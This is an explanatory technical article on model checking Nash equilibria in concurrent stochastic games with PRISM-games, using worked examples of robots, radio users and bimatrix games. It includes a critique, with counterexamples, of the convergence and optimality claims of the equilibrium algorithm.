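# Model checking Nash equilibria in concurrent stochastic games: how the cost grows with game size and imperfect information

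## What is a concurrent stochastic game, and what is there to check in one?

A concurrent stochastic game (CSG), also called a Markov game, is a mathematical model of several agents that act at the same time in an environment where what happens next depends partly on chance. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. Computer scientists use CSGs to study robots that share a floor, devices that share a radio channel, and network defenders who have to guess an intruder's next attack. Probabilistic model checking is one way to analyse these games. A program takes a model of a system and a precisely stated property, and calculates whether the property holds or how probable it is. When the agents have different goals, the property often concerns a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own.

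### Two robots on a grid

*Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. Two robots start in diagonally opposite corners of a square grid, and each has to reach the other's starting corner. At every step, both simultaneously choose a vertical, horizontal or diagonal move towards their goals. With probability q, set to 0.25 in the example, obstacles push a robot in a direction next to the one it chose. A robot that heads north-west therefore moves north-west with probability 0.75, and north or west with probability 0.125 each. If both robots land in the same cell, they crash.

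Suppose the grid is 3 by 3. The robot in the south-west corner chooses north, and the robot in the north-east corner chooses south-west, which would take it to the centre. They crash only if the first robot drifts into the centre (probability 0.125) while the second arrives there as planned (probability 0.75), so the probability of a crash is a little over 9%.

The robot example contains all the parts of a CSG. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the positions of both robots. On a 4-by-4 grid the model has 226 states: the starting position, plus 15 times 15 later ones, since each robot leaves its corner at the first step and cannot come back. A *joint action* is one action for each player, and a player with no choice in a state plays an idle action. The *transition function* assigns to every state and joint action a probability distribution over next states,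 and the 9% above comes from one entry of it. Formally, a CSG consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of states including an initial state, a finite set of actions for each player, a rule for which actions are available in which state, and the transition function. The modeller also attaches labels such as "crash" or "goal1" to states, so that a property can refer to them.

*Rewards* are numbers attached to states, or to a state together with a joint action, and they add up as the game runs. They can represent losses as well as gains. In PRISM's *Robot Coordination*, a web page with the example's full code, each move takes one unit of time, except a move out of a crash, which takes ten.

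A *strategy* maps each history, meaning the sequence of states and joint actions so far, to a probability distribution over the actions now available to the player. Randomness is often necessary because an opponent could exploit a predictable player. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, one of the worked examples on the PRISM website, the tool's optimal strategy plays rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each in any state where nobody has won yet. A *strategy profile* is one strategy for each player, and it determines the probability of every event and the expected value of every reward. Each player's *objective* is one such quantity, such as the probability of reaching the goal within ten steps (a finite-horizon objective) or the expected time to reach it, however long that takes (an infinite-horizon objective).

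### Why the moves must be simultaneous

Two simpler models are special cases of a CSG. In a turn-based stochastic game, exactly one player has a real choice in each state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), one player makes all the choices and everything else is random. An example is a robot alone on the grid with a hazard to avoid.

Modelling simultaneous choices as a sequence of turns can change the answer, because whoever moves later sees what the earlier player did. Kwiatkowska and colleagues built both versions of a futures market in which two investors decide each month whether to invest, the market may bar them from investing, and investors who cash in during the same month earn less. They computed the expected profit that one investor can guarantee over three months if the other investor and the market both work against it. In the turn-based version, the best plan is to invest in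 the first month, when the market is not allowed to bar anyone, for an expected profit of 3.75. In the concurrent version, the investor randomises, investing in the first month with probability of about 0.49, and guarantees an expected profit of about 4.33. The rival must now choose without seeing the investor's choice, so it can't be sure of investing at the same time.

Concurrency does not always change the result. With a single investor against the market, the concurrent and turn-based versions gave the same profit, because the market could work out the investor's best month without seeing the investor's choice.

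### Nash equilibria and the stag hunt

The investor's guarantee comes from a *zero-sum* game, in which one side maximises a quantity and everyone else minimises it. Such games have a *value*, which is the most that one side can secure and the lowest the other side can hold it to. Many situations are *nonzero-sum* games. The two robots, for example, have different goals, but neither profits from the other's failure. The usual solution concept for these games is the *Nash equilibrium* (NE), a strategy profile in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

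The 2020 paper illustrates this with a stag hunt, a classic one-shot game about cooperation. Two of the three players act together as a coalition, so the game can be written as two payoff tables, one for player 1 and one for the coalition. Such a pair of tables is called a *bimatrix game*. Each cell in the table below holds player 1's payoff and then the coalition's.

| | No coalition member cooperates | Half the coalition cooperates | The whole coalition cooperates |
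|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 does not cooperate | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Player 1 cooperates | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

The game has three equilibria. In the first, nobody cooperates and the payoffs are (2, 4). Player 1 would get 0 by cooperating alone, and the coalition would get 2 by cooperating partially or 0 by cooperating fully. In the second, everybody cooperates and the payoffs are (6, 9). Either side would get less by deviating alone. The third is mixed, and its expected payoffs are also (2, 4). Player 1 cooperates with probability 4/9, and the coalition cooperates fully with probability 1/3 and not at all with probability 2/3. Player 1 expects 2 whether it cooperates (a 1/3 chance of 6) or not, so it can't gain by changing its probabilities. The coalition expects 4 from full cooperation (a 4/9 chance of 9), 4 from none, and about 3.8 from partial cooperation, which it never chooses.

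So a game can have more than one Nash equilibrium, and an equilibrium can be bad for everybody. Stability only means that no player gains by moving *alone*, so (2, 4) is an equilibrium even though both players would gain by moving together to (6, 9). A tool that reports equilibrium values therefore needs a rule for choosing among them. The main rule in PRISM-games, the model checker in which Kwiatkowska and colleagues implement their methods, is to pick a *social-welfare-optimal* NE (SWNE), one with the largest sum of the players' values. Here that is (6, 9), which sums to 15, while the other two equilibria each sum to 6.

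When the numbers are costs, such as time or the probability of a fault, the players want them small and the tool looks for the equilibrium with the smallest sum, the social-cost version. Treating the numbers as costs changes which outcomes are equilibria, as well as which equilibrium is best. If the stag-hunt payoffs were costs, the best equilibrium would be (2, 0), where player 1 does not cooperate and the whole coalition does.

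One of the two refinements that extend Nash equilibrium from one-shot games to CSGs is subgame perfection. An equilibrium is *subgame-perfect* if it remains an equilibrium from every state of the game, including states the players would never reach by following it. Without this condition, an equilibrium can depend on a threat that the threatening player would not want to carry out when the time came.

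The other refinement is a tolerance. In an ε-NE, no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. Put together, a strategy profile is a subgame-perfect ε-NE if, for every player and every state,

value of the profile to the player ≥ best value the player could get by deviating alone − ε.

With ε = 0, this is an exact subgame-perfect NE. The tolerance is needed because an exact equilibrium may not exist for infinite-horizon objectives. Under the objectives that PRISM-games handles, an ε-NE exists for every ε > 0.

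Which strategies form an equilibrium depends on the players' objectives. In another small CSG from the 2020 paper, two users share a radio channel and each has energy for one transmission. If both transmit at once, each gets through only with probability q. When each user wants to maximise the probability of getting its message through, there are two SWNE. In each, one user waits while the other transmits, and both messages are certain to arrive. When each user instead wants to be among the first to get through, the only SWNE is for both to transmit immediately, and each succeeds with probability q.

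### What a model checker computes

A model checker takes a model and a formula and works through every state of the model, whereas simulation estimates from a sample of runs. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, distinguish two uses of model checking. For an MDP, *verification* shows that a property holds under every possible strategy, while *strategy synthesis* finds a strategy under which it holds. Checking a game combines the two, because the typical question is whether some players have a strategy that works no matter what the others do.

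The formulas for games come from a logic called rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. Its building blocks are an operator P for probabilities, an operator R for expected rewards, temporal operators such as F ("eventually") and U ("until"), and double angle brackets around the names of the players who act together. Here is a zero-sum formula about the robots:

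`<<rbt1>> Pmax=? [ !crash U<=10 goal1 ]`

Read aloud, it is the question: what is the greatest probability with which robot 1 can make sure of reaching its goal within 10 steps, without crashing on the way, whatever robot 2 does? The exclamation mark stands for "not". Now a nonzero-sum one:

`<<rbt1:rbt2>> max>=2 ( P[ F goal1 ] + P[ !crash U<=10 goal2 ] )`

The colon separates two sides, each with its own objective. The formula means that the robots have a subgame-perfect SWNE in which the probability that robot 1 eventually reaches its goal, plus the probability that robot 2 reaches its goal within 10 steps without crashing, is at least 2. Two probabilities can add up to 2 only if both equal 1, so the formula is true exactly when both robots can succeed with probability 1. With `max=?` in place of `max>=2`, the model checker computes the sum instead of checking whether it is at least 2.

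Formulas can also be nested. For example, one can ask for the greatest probability with which robot 1 can bring about a state from which robot 2 can only expect to need ten steps or more. Answering this requires first knowing which states satisfy the inner condition, which is a practical reason to compute values in all states and not just the initial one. The computation repeatedly solves a small one-shot game in each state, using the results for later states in the payoffs of earlier ones.

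The two kinds of formula give different results on the grid. Kwiatkowska and colleagues first computed the probability with which robot 1 can guarantee to reach its goal without a crash, with no time limit. It was about 0.912 on a 5-by-5 grid, 0.939 on 10 by 10 and 0.958 on 20 by 20. They then let each robot pursue its own goal and computed the SWNE. On grids of 4 by 4 and larger, both robots arrive safely with probability 1, because without a deadline they can keep out of each other's way. The first set of probabilities is lower because it assumes that robot 2 cares only about stopping robot 1, which is reasonable if robot 2 is an attacker but not if it is a colleague.

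If the deadline leaves time only for the diagonal, both robots take it. On a grid with an odd side length, they then enter the centre cell together, and the risk of a crash is high. With slightly more time, the SWNE gives the robots unequal chances because one keeps the diagonal and the other takes a longer route. Neither gains by switching, and the sum of their chances is as large as any equilibrium allows, but an SWNE doesn't have to be fair. On even grids the crash problem disappears because the model counts a crash only when both robots are in the same cell. Two robots that meet head-on in neighbouring cells can swap places, or "jump over each other", as the PRISM page puts it. The model checker's answer is exact for this model, but a modeller who thinks real robots would collide there has to change the model.

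Tool support for checking CSGs is fairly recent. PRISM-games grew out of PRISM, a model checker for MDPs and other models with at most one decision-maker, and at first it handled only turn-based games and zero-sum properties. Algorithms for CSGs existed, but nobody had implemented them in a tool and tried them on realistic cases until 2018, when *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues) extended rPATL and PRISM-games to zero-sum properties of CSGs. The same group added Nash equilibria in *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (preprint 2018, published 2019). Version 3.0 of the tool, described in *PRISM-games 3.0* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020), put both extensions into a general release, along with a new modelling language for simultaneous moves and support for turn-based games with real-time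 clocks. By the time of a 2022 overview (*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*), the framework also covered correlated equilibria, in which the players coordinate through a shared random signal. The project's website lists 3.2.1, from January 2024, as the current version.

### Three things that go by the name of imperfect information

Players in these games can lack information in three different ways.

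Players in a CSG move simultaneously, so none of them sees the others' current choices. They see these choices afterwards, and a strategy takes the whole history as input, including past joint actions. Not seeing current choices is why strategies are randomised and why the tool has to solve a one-shot game in each state. In an MDP or a turn-based game, picking the best action is enough.

The transition probabilities may also be unknown, although the definition of a CSG requires exact values. In the robot example, q is 0.25, and an answer computed for 0.25 need not hold for 0.3. In the zero-sum results plotted on the PRISM page, robot 1's guaranteed chance of arriving safely falls as q rises, although on large grids it later recovers because robot 2 also loses control of its movements. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) calls requiring exact probabilities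 unrealistic in many real settings, particularly when they are estimated from data. It proposes the interval CSG, in which each probability is known only to lie between two bounds and the analysis assumes the worst case within them.

The last kind is ignorance of the state. Robot 1 in the example always knows exactly where robot 2 is. The definition of a strategy includes the same assumption, since a strategy's input is the true sequence of states. A real robot's camera has a limited view, so two different states may look the same to it. A player with such *partial observation* has to act on a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) study a version in which one agent sees its surroundings only through a neural network while its opponent sees everything,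 and apply it to a vehicle and a pedestrian. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) also deals with agents that perceive through neural networks, but assumes that decisions can depend on the full state, because dropping the assumption would cause "a significant increase in complexity".

Standard CSG model checking, including all the results above for the robots, the investors and the radio users, assumes that the probabilities are exact and that every player sees the state.

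## How does a model checker compute a Nash equilibrium?

PRISM-games finds equilibria by working backwards from the end of the game. It starts with what each player gets when no steps remain, uses those values to solve every state with one step left, and continues from there. For a formula with two sides that each have an objective, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a procedure with five steps:

1. Merge the players on each side into one player, which leaves a two-player game.
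2. In every state, build a bimatrix game whose payoffs come from the current values of the possible next states.
3. Find the equilibria of that bimatrix game with an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas over numbers.
4. Keep an equilibrium with the largest sum, and store its two payoffs as the new values of the state.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 as many times as the formula's deadline allows or, if there is no deadline, until the values stop changing much.

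The two radio users from the previous section are enough to show how this works. Each has energy for one transmission and wants its own message to get through. A user who transmits alone always succeeds. If both transmit at once, each succeeds with probability q, set here to 0.25. With a deadline of two steps, the formula is:

`<<usr1:usr2>> max=? ( P[ !out1 U<=2 sent1 ] + P[ !out2 U<=2 sent2 ] )`

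The label `sent1` marks the states in which user 1 has successfully sent its message, and `out1` marks those in which user 1 has used up its energy without doing so.

### Merging the players into two

This example has only two players, so no players need to be merged. With three users, a formula might put user 1 on one side and users 2 and 3 on the other. The model checker then builds a *coalition game*, which treats each side as one player. This game has the same states, transition probabilities and rewards as the original, but an action of the merged player consists of one action for each member. Two users who can each transmit or wait become one player with four actions.

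Merging users into a coalition assumes that they agree on a joint choice at every step and share a single objective. The merged player's strategy is a probability distribution over the four combinations, so it can let user 2 transmit half the time and user 3 the other half, and never both. Users who randomise separately can't produce this split. Three or more sides with separate objectives need a different method, which a later section covers.

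### Building the payoff tables

Take a state s, and let v₁(s′) and v₂(s′) be the current values of a next state s′ for the two sides. If the sides choose actions a and b, the payoff to side i is

rᵢ(s) + rᵢ(s, a, b) + Σ δ(s, a, b)(s′) · vᵢ(s′),

where rᵢ(s) and rᵢ(s, a, b) are side i's rewards for the state and for the joint action, δ(s, a, b)(s′) is the probability of moving to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. In words, the payoff is what the side collects now plus what it can expect afterwards. If the objective is a probability, there are no rewards and only the sum remains. The value is then 1 in states where the side has reached its goal and 0 in states where it no longer can.

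With one step left, the radio users face this bimatrix game. Each cell holds user 1's probability of success and then user 2's.

| One step left | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 transmits | 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0 |
| User 1 waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each user does better by transmitting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to transmit, with values (0.25, 0.25). The cells (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a larger sum, but the tool only compares equilibria, and these cells are not equilibria because the waiting user would gain by transmitting.

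With two steps left, the table is different.

| Two steps left | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 transmits | 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 1 |
| User 1 waits | 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |

If both transmit now, neither has energy for the second step, so the payoffs are the same as before. If both wait, they play the one-step game next, so the cell holds that game's value, (0.25, 0.25). If only one transmits, its message gets through, and the other can transmit alone in the second step.

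### When one side's outcome is final

PRISM-games gets the 1 for the user who goes second by solving an MDP, which is easier than solving a bimatrix game at each state. Once user 1's message is through, nothing that happens later affects user 1's result, so the tool treats both players as a single team and computes the best result the team can get for user 2. For probabilities, the tool makes this switch when one side has reached its goal, can no longer reach it, or has run out of time. For an expected reward collected until a goal, it switches only when one side has reached the goal.

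Kwiatkowska and colleagues justify the switch by noting that the side whose outcome is final gets the same result whatever it does, so any strategy is a best response for it. The other side can't do better than it would with full cooperation. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a larger sum of the two sides' values.

Such a state can have other equilibria, though. A robot that has reached its goal loses nothing by blocking the other robot's way, so blocking is also a best response. The rule of choosing the largest sum excludes this. Gabriel Santos, who developed the method in his doctoral thesis, *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties* (2020), explains that "collaborate" here means that the sides play their equilibrium strategies and then cooperate fully once either has reached its goal. If the real robots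 switch off on arrival, the modeller has to build that into the model, because otherwise the computed values may be too high.

### Finding the equilibria

The usual equations for an equilibrium multiply one player's unknown probabilities by the other's, which makes them hard to solve. PRISM-games avoids these products with a method called *labelled polytopes*. In an equilibrium, each action is either never used by its player or a best response to the other player's strategy. The method therefore labels a strategy with each action it never uses and each of the opponent's actions that is a best response to it. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action of both players appears among their labels.

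In the two-step game, let x be the probability that user 1 transmits now and y the probability that user 2 does. User 1 expects 0.25y + (1 − y) from transmitting and y + 0.25(1 − y) from waiting, so transmitting is a best response when y is at most 0.5 and waiting is one when y is at least 0.5. The same holds for user 2 with x in place of y. This gives four conditions, one for each action:

- x = 0 or y ≤ 0.5 (user 1 transmits)
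- x = 1 or y ≥ 0.5 (user 1 waits)
- y = 0 or x ≤ 0.5 (user 2 transmits)
- y = 1 or x ≥ 0.5 (user 2 waits)

No condition contains a product of x and y. Each is an either-or statement about linear inequalities, which SMT solvers handle well. The conditions have three solutions. In the first, x = 1 and y = 0, so user 1 goes first. In the second, x = 0 and y = 1, so user 2 goes first. Both solutions have value (1, 1). In the third, x = y = 0.5 and each user's expected value is 0.625.

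If one side has l actions and the other has m, there are l + m such conditions, and the probabilities on each side must be non-negative and add up to 1. Santos applies this to the stag hunt from the previous section, which has five conditions. Let x now be the probability that player 1 cooperates. For partial cooperation to be a best response, the coalition must do at least as well with it as with no cooperation, which requires x ≥ 0.5, and at least as well as with full cooperation, which requires x ≤ 0.4. No x satisfies both, so the coalition never cooperates partially in any equilibrium. That leaves a game with two actions on each side, and its conditions give the three equilibria listed earlier.

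An SMT solver returns one solution at a time, so the tool adds a constraint that rules out the solution it has just found and runs the solver again, until no solution remains. Kwiatkowska and colleagues described this loop in their 2019 paper. In their 2020 paper, they describe the constraint as ruling out *supports*, the sets of actions that the strategies play with nonzero probability. A player with two actions has three possible supports (the first action, the second, or both), so a game with two actions on each side has nine pairs of supports. In the two-step radio game, three of the nine pairs contain an equilibrium.

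Sometimes all nine do. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example in which each player's payoff depends only on the other player's choice:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
| a₂ | 1, 4 | 0, 4 |

Neither player can change its own payoff, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. The best is a₂ with b₁, with payoffs (1, 4). The solver has to check all nine pairs of supports to confirm this, and the number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of actions.

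Before calling the solver, the tool discards any action that is always worse than another. In the one-step radio game, this removes waiting for both users, and only one cell remains. The tool can't safely discard an action just because it is never better than another. In the example above, a₂ always gives player 1 the same payoff as a₁, but discarding a₂ would lose the equilibrium with the largest sum.

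### Choosing one equilibrium

The two-step radio game has three equilibria. Two have payoffs of (1, 1), and the third, a mixed equilibrium, has payoffs that sum to 1.25. The tool keeps one of the first two because their payoffs have the larger sum, 2, and then enters (1, 1) in the payoff tables of earlier steps. It may keep either of them, which doesn't affect the users' success probabilities but does determine who goes first.

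In other games, two equilibria can have the same sum but divide it differently. PRISM-games then chooses the one with the higher value for player 1. The 2019 version preferred an equilibrium with equal payoffs if there was one among the best, and favoured player 1 only if there wasn't. An analyst who reads the players' individual values therefore needs to know which rule produced them. The order in which the formula names the two sides can also matter.

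When the players minimise costs, the tool reverses the sign of every payoff, finds the equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs, and reverses the signs of the resulting values. In the MDPs it minimises instead of maximising.

### The simpler zero-sum case

None of this search is necessary if the two sides have opposite goals. Suppose that user 2 only wants to stop user 1's message from getting through. User 1's payoffs with two steps left are the first numbers in the two-step table above, and user 2's payoffs no longer matter separately. The value is the largest v for which user 1 has some probability x of transmitting such that

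- 0.25x + (1 − x) ≥ v (if user 2 transmits)
- x + 0.25(1 − x) ≥ v (if user 2 waits)

with x between 0 and 1. This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves it efficiently. The solution is x = 0.5 and v = 0.625. A second linear program, the dual of the first, gives user 2's best strategy.

A zero-sum game has only one value, so the tool needs to solve only one linear program per state and step. Several strategies may achieve that value, but the tool doesn't need to compare them. A bimatrix game can have several equilibria with different values, so the tool has to find them before it can select the best one.

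Against a hostile user 2, user 1 can guarantee success with probability 1 − 0.75/n in n steps, which is 0.625 for two steps, 0.75 for three and 0.8125 for four. If both users instead pursue their own goals, the equilibrium gives each certain success with only two steps.

### Objectives with and without deadlines

If both objectives have a deadline, the tool repeats the calculation once for each step and then stops. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe the result as exact because it solves the complete finite game by backward induction.

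The two deadlines can differ. Suppose user 1 has one step and user 2 has two. If user 1 doesn't transmit in the first step, it loses its chance, and the tool switches to an MDP for user 2, who can still transmit in the second. The payoffs are (0.25, 0.25) if both transmit in the first step, (1, 1) if only user 1 does, and (0, 1) in the other two cases. User 1 now always does better by transmitting, so user 2's best response is to wait. In the only equilibrium, user 1 goes first and the payoffs are (1, 1).

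Without deadlines, there is no last step to start from, so the tool uses value iteration. It starts with the value 0 for both sides in every state where neither outcome is final, and repeats steps 2 to 4. Santos shows this with repeated matching pennies. In each round, both players show heads or tails. Player 1 earns a point if the coins match, player 2 earns one if they differ, and the game ends after the round with probability p. In every iteration, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time. If p is 0.5, the sums of the two values after successive iterations are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. They approach 2, or 1/p in general, the expected number of rounds.

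The tool stops when the sum of the players' values changes by less than a small tolerance between successive iterations. It compares sums rather than individual values because the largest sum in a bimatrix game is unique, but there may be more than one way to divide it between the players. A small difference between two iterations doesn't bound the distance from the true value, so the result is an approximation with an unknown error.

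Some formulas combine the two kinds, such as the nonzero-sum robot formula from the previous section, where robot 1 has unlimited time and robot 2 has ten steps. For this formula, the tool builds a larger game in which every state also contains a step counter. The counter runs from 0 to 11 and then stays at 11, and robot 2's goal only counts while the counter is at most 10. Neither objective needs a deadline in the new game, so the tool can use value iteration for both. Because the counter has 12 possible values, the 226 states of the 4-by-4 grid can become as many as 2,712.

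### What a strategy has to remember

The tool can also return the strategies that produce the values. For each bimatrix game, it stores the probabilities with which the two sides play their actions. If there is a deadline, it needs a separate set for every state and every number of steps left. For example, in the same state, one of the radio users should wait when two steps are left, but both should transmit when one step is left.

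Without a deadline, the tool keeps only the choices from the last iteration, so each state has one set of probabilities. Equilibrium strategies, unlike zero-sum ones, also need one bit of memory to record whether the tool has switched to an MDP. For example, if a robot can drive through its goal and continue, its current position doesn't show whether it has already been there. Once it reaches the goal, both robots follow the MDP strategy, which doesn't need to randomise.

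### Why play must not go on undecided

For nonzero-sum objectives without a deadline, the algorithm requires that every player's objective is eventually settled with probability 1, from every state and whatever strategies the players use. If the objective is "φ₁ until φ₂", play must reach a state in which φ₂ is true or φ₁ is false. If it is an expected reward collected until φ, play must reach a state in which φ is true.

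The radio users break this condition if they have no deadline, since both can wait forever. In the first step of value iteration, the two cells in which only one user transmits are already worth (1, 1), because the other user's MDP has no deadline either. The cell in which both wait is worth (0, 0), and the tool keeps the value (1, 1). In the second iteration, the cell in which both wait takes this value, so it is also worth (1, 1). Waiting together is now an equilibrium of the table, since a user who transmits instead also gets 1. The sum of the users' values is 2 for the second time in a row, so the tool stops.

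The tool now keeps the choices from this last iteration, but several equilibria have the same payoffs and the tie-breaking rule can't separate them. If it keeps the one in which both users wait, the resulting strategy profile has them wait at every step. Neither message ever gets through, so the profile is worth (0, 0), although the reported value is (1, 1). It isn't even an equilibrium, because either user could transmit and succeed. With a deadline of three steps, the same choice would be harmless, because the tool would have stored separate choices for two steps left, in which one user transmits.

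The values can also fail to converge. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a game with two states, where player 1 decides in the first and player 2 in the second whether to stop the game or pass to the other state. Stopping in the first state is worth (1/4, 3/4), and stopping in the second is worth (3/4, 1/4), so each player wants the other to stop. In the first iteration, both players stop. In the second, each passes because the other is about to stop. In the third, neither gains by passing, because the other would pass back. The values of the first state alternate between (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4) forever. Their sum is always 1, so a convergence test on the sum would not detect the problem. In a second example, which has rewards, the sums alternate too.

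The condition prevents both failures because, if every outcome becomes final with probability 1 under all strategies, the chance that an outcome is still open after n steps approaches zero as n grows. Cutting the game off after n steps then has little effect on the payoffs of any strategy profile, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues prove that the values converge and that the strategies form an ε-NE after enough iterations. Zero-sum probabilities need no such condition, because an additional step can never lower the value. Zero-sum rewards need a similar condition if some rewards are negative.

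In the radio example, a small change to the model is enough. Suppose the channel closes for good with probability 0.01 after every step, so waiting lowers a user's chance of success. In the first iteration, the user who transmits first succeeds for certain and the other succeeds with probability 0.99, so the two best equilibria have values (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). The tie-breaking rule picks (1, 0.99). In the second iteration, if both users wait, user 1 succeeds with probability only 0.99 and would rather transmit, so waiting together is not an equilibrium. The value stays at (1, 0.99), and the strategy from the last iteration has user 1 transmit at once.

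The condition is weaker than requiring the game to end, since play may continue after the outcomes are final. The tool can check it with standard graph algorithms before computing any values. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that the condition did not limit their case studies, but they had changed some of the models to satisfy it. A modeller who does the same should check that the change, such as making a channel eventually close, also makes sense for the real system.

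## What does the computed equilibrium guarantee, and what can no algorithm decide?

Kwiatkowska and colleagues claim that the strategies PRISM-games returns for a nonzero-sum formula form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium has a larger sum of values. If both objectives have a deadline, the first claim holds exactly. Without deadlines, it depends on a theorem whose proof has a gap. The second claim is false in general, even with deadlines, but the reported sum is still a useful lower limit on the largest sum.

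### How close the strategies are to an equilibrium

If a game meets the condition from the previous section, that every outcome eventually becomes final, then by the theorem, for any tolerance ε > 0 there is a number N such that the strategies from iteration N or any later iteration form a subgame-perfect ε-SWNE.

The proof treats n iterations as backward induction on the game shortened to n steps, which gives an exact equilibrium of the shortened game. If n is large enough, moving to the full game changes the value of the profile and the value of the best deviation by at most ε/2 each.

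The theorem gives no formula for N, so the tool can't determine when it has done enough iterations. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that stopping when successive values are close doesn't guarantee accuracy even for MDPs. Suppose a process reaches its goal with a probability of one in a hundred million at each step, and otherwise tries again. It eventually succeeds with probability 1, but value iteration starts from 0 and adds only about one hundred-millionth per iteration. After a million iterations the value is about 0.01 and changes by one part in a million each time, so a test with that relative tolerance would stop and report 0.01.

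For MDPs and turn-based zero-sum games, researchers have solved this problem by computing lower and upper bounds on each state's value and stopping when the two are close. Kwiatkowska and colleagues suggest investigating the same approach for concurrent stochastic games.

For every infinite-horizon nonzero-sum property in their case studies, they also measured ε for the returned strategies. It was always 0, meaning no player could gain by deviating. Anyone can repeat this check on a new model, and it is worth doing because the theorem can fail. Fixing one side's strategy leaves an MDP for the other side, and solving that MDP gives the best deviation.

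### Values that never settle

The two-state game from the previous section, in which each player wants the other to stop, violates the theorem's condition because play can go on forever. But its values still alternate when the game is changed to satisfy the condition.

As before, stopping is worth (0.25, 0.75) in player 1's state and (0.75, 0.25) in player 2's. Passing now leads to the other state with probability 0.9 and ends the game with probability 0.1, in which case neither player gets anything. The game therefore ends with probability 1 under all strategies.

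| Iteration | Choice in both states | Value of the first state | Value of the second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 2 | pass | 0.675, 0.225 | 0.225, 0.675 |
| 3 | stop | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 4 | pass | 0.675, 0.225 | 0.225, 0.675 |

In iteration 2, player 1 passes because 0.9 × 0.75 is more than 0.25. In iteration 3, passing would give player 1 only 0.9 × 0.225, so it stops, and the cycle repeats. The strategies from the last iteration are not close to an equilibrium, however long the computation runs. If both players stop, player 1 can raise its value in the first state from 0.25 to 0.675 by passing. If both pass, neither gets anything, and either could get 0.25 by stopping. Yet the game has a simple equilibrium, in which player 1 always stops and player 2 always passes.

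The proof has a gap in the step from payoffs to equilibria. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show that the payoffs of the shortened games converge, and conclude that their equilibrium values converge too. But a tiny change in payoffs can change an equilibrium greatly. Here, the player with the last move has to stop, so the player before it passes, and so on back to the start. The first choice therefore depends on whether n is even or odd, even if play almost never lasts n steps.

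The theorem's conclusion does hold when the values settle. Suppose that no player's value in any state changed by more than δ in the last iteration, and that the game lasts at most T steps on average, whatever the players do. Treating the values as final then causes an error of at most δ per step, so the value of the strategies and the value of the best deviation are each off by at most δT, and no player can gain more than 2δT by deviating. The tool's own test is weaker because it checks only the sum of the two players' values. In the alternating game this sum swings between 1 and 0.9, so at least the test would not report convergence.

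Another fix is to keep a separate set of choices for each number of steps left, as the tool does for deadlines. In the example, the players would follow the equilibrium of the shortened game for n steps. The game ends within those steps with probability at least 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so the possible gain from deviating shrinks towards 0 as n grows. However, the players have to keep count of the steps, up to n.

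### Is it the best equilibrium?

The other half of the theorem is that the equilibrium has the largest sum. Kwiatkowska and colleagues infer this from the fact that the tool picks an SWNE of the bimatrix game in every state and at every step. The inference fails in a small game that two players play twice, adding up their payoffs:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| D | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
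| E | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When the game is played once, it has three equilibria: both players choose D, with payoffs (3, 3); both choose E, with payoffs (1, 1); or both choose D with probability 1/4 and E with probability 3/4, with expected payoffs (0.75, 0.75). Neither player chooses C in any equilibrium, because a better action is always available.

Backward induction picks (D, D) in the second round, because its sum is the largest. This adds 3 to every payoff in the first round, which doesn't change the equilibria, so the tool picks (D, D) again. Each player gets 6, and the sum is 12.

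Now suppose that both players choose C in the first round. In the second round they choose D if both chose C, and E otherwise. Each player gets 4 + 3 = 7, for a total of 14. A player who switches to D in the first round gets 5 + 1 = 6, so nobody gains by deviating. No equilibrium has a total above 14, because the first round is worth at most 8 in total and the second round must be an equilibrium of the single-round game, which is worth at most 6.

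The definitions in the 2020 paper allow this profile, because strategies there may depend on past joint actions, so the players can react to the first round. The profile is also subgame-perfect in either of two senses. Kwiatkowska and colleagues require an equilibrium from every state. *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026) calls this an "everywhere" Nash equilibrium and reserves "subgame-perfect" for a profile that is an equilibrium after every history. The profile meets both definitions because (D, D) and (E, E) are equilibria of the second round and the threat to play E is credible.

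The 2020 paper formally defines SWNE only for one-shot games. One could define a subgame-perfect SWNE of a longer game as the result of choosing the best equilibrium at each step. The tool would then be correct by definition, but this definition is not equivalent to requiring an equilibrium with the largest sum of the players' values.

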